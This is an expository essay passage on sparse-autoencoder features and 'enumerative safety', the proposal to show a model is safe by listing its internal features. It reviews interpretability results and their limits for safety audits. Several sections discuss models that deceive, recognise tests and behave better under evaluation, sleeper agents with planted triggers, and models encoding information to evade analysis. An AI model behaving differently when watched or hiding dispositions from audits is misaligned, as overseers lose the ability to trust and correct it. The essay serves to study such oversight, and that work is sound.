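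A realist can also appeal to causal effect. A latent in a trained network may contribute to correct predictions, and we can test this by changing it. A random network predicts text too poorly for any latent to help explain its success. Korznikov and colleagues' editing scores give this reply some support, because completely random directions did worse than learned ones. However, the test trains a mask to select which latents to change, so a suitable combination of latents can succeed even if none of them is a unit that the network uses.

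### Shared structure without shared units

Even a perfect match between two trained networks might not show that they have the same features. Suppose one network stores the strengths of "car" and "cat" as c and k, and another stores their sum and difference. The two networks represent three images as follows:

| Image | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Car only | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
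| Cat only | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

In the first network, the image with both is at a distance of 1 from each of the others, which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. In the second, the distances are √2 and 2. Every distance has grown by the same factor, so each image has the same nearest neighbours, and the networks would match perfectly on a measure that ignores overall scale, even though they use different variables. Most evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is of this kind, so it cannot be used to choose between the two pairs of variables.

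Matching individual latents comes closer to comparing units, but the match may come from the SAEs. For example, SAEs for two networks could have perfectly matching latents for the nine combinations of colour and shape, even if those combinations aren't units in either network.

SAEs for different networks may also find similar features because they tend to find whatever is most common in the data. In a second version of their test with 3,200 known directions, Korznikov and colleagues made some directions active far more often than others. TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent of the directions and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. SAEs for different networks could therefore find the same common properties of text and still miss most of what each network represents.

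Small networks can share structure but have different units. In a 2023 study cited by Lan and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues trained separate networks on the same mathematical tasks, including modular addition. The networks all drew on one family of features and circuits, but each used an arbitrary selection from it. For example, two networks might both add numbers by turning them into angles, but the angles might repeat at different intervals. Examining the first network would let someone predict the second one's general method, but not which intervals it used.

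## Safety claims that rest on listing a model's features

The dispute about features matters most in practice for enumerative safety, the proposal to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave it as a large part of their reason for studying superposition. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and thought a list of every feature would be a promising tool.

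Behavioural tests can't give this confidence because they cover only the inputs someone tried. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, notes that machine learning usually concerns average performance over a known range of inputs. A claim such as "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. Nobody can go through every input, but a complete set of features would give researchers "a hook to enumerate over" instead. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. It would require a solution to superposition and methods that work on very large models.

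A full list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, since it could hardly summarize a novel about a liar otherwise. They therefore suggest showing that the features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain circuits, rather than that the model has no "deception" feature. A developer might accept that such a feature affects summaries of novels but want to show that it never affects what the model reports about its own work. To support that claim, researchers would need to know how the features affect one another as well as what they are.

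### Four premises

The simplest version of enumerative safety is an argument with four premises:

1. The list contains every feature of the model.
2. A reviewer can understand each item on its own.
3. Any harmful disposition would appear as an item on the list.
4. Harmless items do not combine to produce harm.

If all four are true and every item is harmless, the model has no harmful disposition. The subtler version drops the fourth premise and examines the circuits instead, but it still needs a complete list. The objections from earlier sections threaten different premises:

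| Premise | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|
| The list is complete | SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and if the right units depend on the purpose, no single list is the complete one |
| Each item makes sense alone | The meaning of a direction may depend on the context or on what the rest of the network does with it |
| Harm appears as an item | A network may have tacit dispositions that no part of it represents |
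| Harmless items stay harmless together | A list of active concepts does not show how the model combines them |

The argument depends on what "feature" means, and the word is ambiguous. If features are latents, the first premise is trivially true, because a dictionary contains all its own latents. But the third premise is plausible only if the list covers everything that shapes the model's behaviour. An argument that uses one sense of "feature" to establish the first premise and another to establish the third does not show that the model is safe.

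The coloured shapes show why a complete list may not be enough. A network might produce something dangerous only when it is shown a blue square. A reviewer could find "blue square" on the list of nine combinations and trace its effect, but the list of six colours and shapes has only "blue" and "square", which are harmless on their own. Both lists are complete, but the fourth premise is false for the second one. In a large model, nobody would know in advance which combinations needed their own entry.

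The first premise is also a problem for realists because some features may be extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A property that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear only about three times in the 300 million that Leask and colleagues used to train each of their GPT-2 SAEs. A latent for something so rare would do little to reduce an SAE's training loss. But a complete list would be most useful for finding harmful dispositions with rare triggers, because ordinary testing would probably miss them.

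### The cost of reading the list

A large company could review every latent in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 34 million. At one minute per latent, the review would take about 283 working years of 2,000 hours, so 283 people could finish it in about a year. Reading only the 12 million live latents would take 100 working years.

Reviewing combinations of latents would be much harder. The 34 million latents form about 578 trillion pairs, which would take 4.8 billion working years to review at one minute per pair. Most pairs probably have no important effect together, but reviewers would first have to work out which ones do. If reviewers also wrongly flagged one harmless latent in a thousand, they would have about 34,000 false alarms to investigate.

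Olah suggests two ways to make the task smaller. The first relies on families of similar features that differ in one or two respects. For example, some language models seem to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language, so a reviewer might understand thousands of these neurons through one rule. People can similarly understand a large database from its structure without reading every entry. This approach would save a lot of time, but a reviewer who checked only the rule could miss a harmful exception.

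The second is to have AI models do the reviewing. Researchers already use language models to label latents, and Olah thinks interpretability may eventually have to rely on automation. He would still prefer human analysis where possible, partly because it is unclear whether we should trust one AI system to audit another. There may be ways to address this concern, but he expects many of them to make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

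### Existence claims and absence claims

Claiming that a model contains no representation that makes it deceive users requires a complete account of what the model contains, while claiming that it does contain such a representation does not.

To support the existence claim, researchers need to find one structure, show that it predicts deception, and show that changing it changes how often the model deceives. They could still be wrong, for instance if the change works through a pathway the model does not normally use. But they don't have to divide the rest of the network into features or show that the structure is a canonical unit. If a different SAE spread the same structure over three latents, the claim would still be true.

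A claim that something harmful is absent from a network is a claim about everything in that network. Elhage and colleagues describe the aim as a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of computation, meaning the ability to make claims about all of them. This requires an account of every kind of thing in the network that could cause harm. If researchers assume that all representations are directions and find no harmful direction, they have not ruled out a harmful curved representation or a tacit disposition.

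Barez and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of how such claims go wrong. In one, researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and report finding no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70 per cent. In the other, a safety team examines the 1,000 latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team could be wrong because a latent with a harmless label can contribute to deception.

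Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much they examined and word their conclusions to match. They prefer "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores" to "no deception circuit exists". The narrower statement also claims an absence, but only within a set the researchers defined, so it can be true even if features are not a well-defined kind. How reassuring it is depends on how likely such a circuit is to be among the other 90 per cent.

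An SAE is also a separate network, so the model may contain a mechanism that the SAE lacks. Barez and colleagues consider a clean result from such a proxy "far from a useful guarantee" where safety is critical.

Even in very small networks, researchers have thought an explanation was complete and later found that it was not. Barez and colleagues cite the explanation that Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 for networks trained on mathematical tasks. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. A claim in 2023 that these networks contained nothing else important would have been premature, even though the original analysis was careful.

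### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing whether SAEs help with a practical safety task, detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to support ambitious uses, they should already make something new possible.

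The researchers compared classifiers based on SAE latents with linear probes, which predict from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They trained both on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others, from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

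Instead, the linear probe did best on unfamiliar requests, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers with a single latent were much worse and could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of request but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

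The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. Scores fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of request, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had therefore lost some information about harmful intent that a simple weighted sum could recover from the original activations. The loss was small, but a reviewer who examined only an SAE's dictionary could not have recovered the missing information.

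Smith and colleagues were unsure why the SAEs did worse. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or represented them badly, in which case better training might help. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, since what counts as harmful depends partly on the people who label the data. In that case, even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for harmful intent. This would be a serious problem for the premise that harm appears on the list, because a property could be easy to read from activations and still not appear there.

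The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. An early SAE classifier had relied on a latent for question marks, which led the researchers to notice that the harmless training data contained questions and the harmful data did not. They corrected this and similar differences before the final comparison. Without the corrections, the linear probe might have learned these differences too and done worse on unfamiliar requests.

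*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a larger study covering 113 classification tasks, found similar results. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. The simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in datasets.

After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from finding a canonical set of concepts, and were unsure whether "true concepts" exist. They did not consider any single negative result decisive, but were more concerned that researchers had found so few practical tasks on which SAEs did better than simpler methods.

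By December 2025, priorities had shifted further. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, with progress measured on simpler tasks that stand in for the real goals. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) explained why the team stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarized him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". A post about the interview, *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, quotes Nanda as doubting that interpretability could give "robust guarantees" but saying that it has already produced results useful for safety.

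This is evidence that one leading team no longer considers listing every feature a realistic goal. It is weaker evidence about whether features are real, because a network could have canonical units that are too numerous to list or too hard to find.

### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

The negative results may reflect a poor choice of tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests or make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge already has a concept in mind, and can do this well without an SAE, for example by training a probe or prompting the model. An SAE's reconstruction also cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation it was computed from.

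SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept to look for. For example, a language model wrote a couplet whose lines ended with "grab it" and "rabbit". Researchers found that latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that conclusion. A researcher using a probe would first have had to think of looking for "rabbit" at that point.

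Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less damage in this kind of work, because researchers can check a discovery afterwards. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, researchers can check the headlines and reader numbers directly. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs in the same way to find undesirable behaviours in language models and to learn what high-stakes decision tools, such as hiring systems, rely on. A later version, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, makes the same distinction.

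This argument supports the hope that enumerative safety's list of features would reveal unexpected dangers, but not the hope that it would provide a guarantee, because checking discoveries afterwards doesn't show what the list left out. If an SAE suggests 50 possible problems with a model, researchers can check them and find that 10 aren't real, but they still won't know how many real problems it missed. The findings of Kantamneni and colleagues are also a reason to compare SAEs with simpler methods in discovery tasks, although finding accidental patterns in a dataset is only one kind of discovery.

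### Internal evidence in audits

Some of developers' safety work in 2025 needed only a few internal directions. Anthropic, for example, studied whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. A model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. By weakening the relevant representation, researchers can see how the model behaves when it is less likely to recognize the test. Nanda concluded from Anthropic's work that simple steering had been more effective than more complex methods.

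A test like this can show that a particular change affects behaviour, even if the direction is not a canonical unit and nobody knows the model's other features. But if behaviour stays the same, there are at least two explanations: the model would behave equally well outside tests, or it can still recognize the test in some other way. Choosing between them involves an absence claim.

Barez and colleagues discuss sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Standard behavioural tests can miss this behaviour, but MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' activations. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, which makes the task easier than searching for an unknown disposition.

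None of these results depends on a complete list of features, and Anthropic's researchers had suggested that their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was far from complete. Developers often describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. A finding about one internal direction can be useful in a system card even if the developer doesn't claim to have found all the others.

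### What a clean result is worth

The best defence of partial lists is that safety evidence does not have to be conclusive. Smith and colleagues argue that a good approximation may be enough to debug strange failures or detect a model that is only pretending to share its developers' aims. The value of a partial list depends on how many harmful dispositions it would reveal.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a harmful disposition before anyone examines its internals. The table shows how this chance changes if the method wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless models.

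| Harmful models the method would catch | Chance of harm after a clean result | Chance of harm after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 69% |
| 70% | 3% | 89% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |

A method that would catch 70 per cent of harmful models is well worth using, since a clean result lowers the probability that a model is harmful by about two thirds. If the method would catch only 20 per cent, a clean result hardly lowers that probability, but a warning is still strong evidence of harm. An incomplete dictionary can therefore be much better for showing that a feature is present than for showing that it is absent.

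To estimate what share of harmful models a method would catch, researchers can train models to have known harmful dispositions and count how many the method finds. If it finds 7 out of 10, the estimate is 70 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. The remaining risk after a clean result in the example could therefore be from about 0.8 to 7 per cent. Testing more models would narrow this range.

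More tests on planted dispositions would not show whether they resemble dispositions that arise by accident. If accidental ones are more often tacit, or spread over many parts of the network, the tests will make the method look better than it is. A capable model might also learn to encode information in ways that are hard to analyse, as Barez and colleagues warn. Scepticism about features therefore matters even to someone who wants only probabilities, because it affects how far we can trust the estimated catch rate.

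A second method can reduce the risk further if it finds different problems. If we ignore false alarms, a second method that independently catches half of harmful models would lower the remaining risk from about 3 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If it catches only models the first method would also have caught, the risk stays at about 3 per cent. This is why Olah worries about methods that fail together. Barez and colleagues recommend combining interpretability with behavioural tests, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification. They also think developers should generally be able to release a model that meets well-defined practical thresholds, even without understanding it completely, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses.

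### Claims that do not need canonical units

If networks have no canonical units, several weaker safety claims can still be true and useful:

- **Detection:** a probe identifies harmful requests with a stated accuracy on stated kinds of input.
- **Control:** changing a certain direction makes a harmful behaviour less common in the conditions tested.
- **Limited search:** researchers examined a defined set of latents or circuits and found nothing harmful in it.
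- **Limited remainder:** whatever a description leaves out cannot change the model's behaviour by more than a stated amount.

The first three do not establish what happens outside the tested conditions or the searched set. The fourth could provide something closer to a guarantee. Greenspan and colleagues propose looking for such limits with ideas from renormalisation, a framework physicists use to describe a system at a chosen level of detail and work out which finer details they can ignore. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

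Suppose a network takes a harmful action only if a certain internal score exceeds 5, and in a simplified description of the network the score never exceeds 3. If the details the description omits can raise the score by at most 1, the network cannot take the action, but if they can raise it by 3, the description provides no guarantee. Researchers could establish such a limit without listing the omitted details or agreeing on how to divide them into features. Two different descriptions could support the same conclusion if the effect of the details each one omits had a strict enough limit.

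Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and do not claim that neural networks fit the physical theory exactly. They hope to find guarantees, or at least ways to tell when fine details are safe to ignore. One obstacle is the worst case, where details that hardly matter on average may matter a great deal, as with the tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. A limit estimated from ordinary inputs would not cover such cases. To claim that a model will never do something, researchers would have to show that the limit holds for every input the model might receive.
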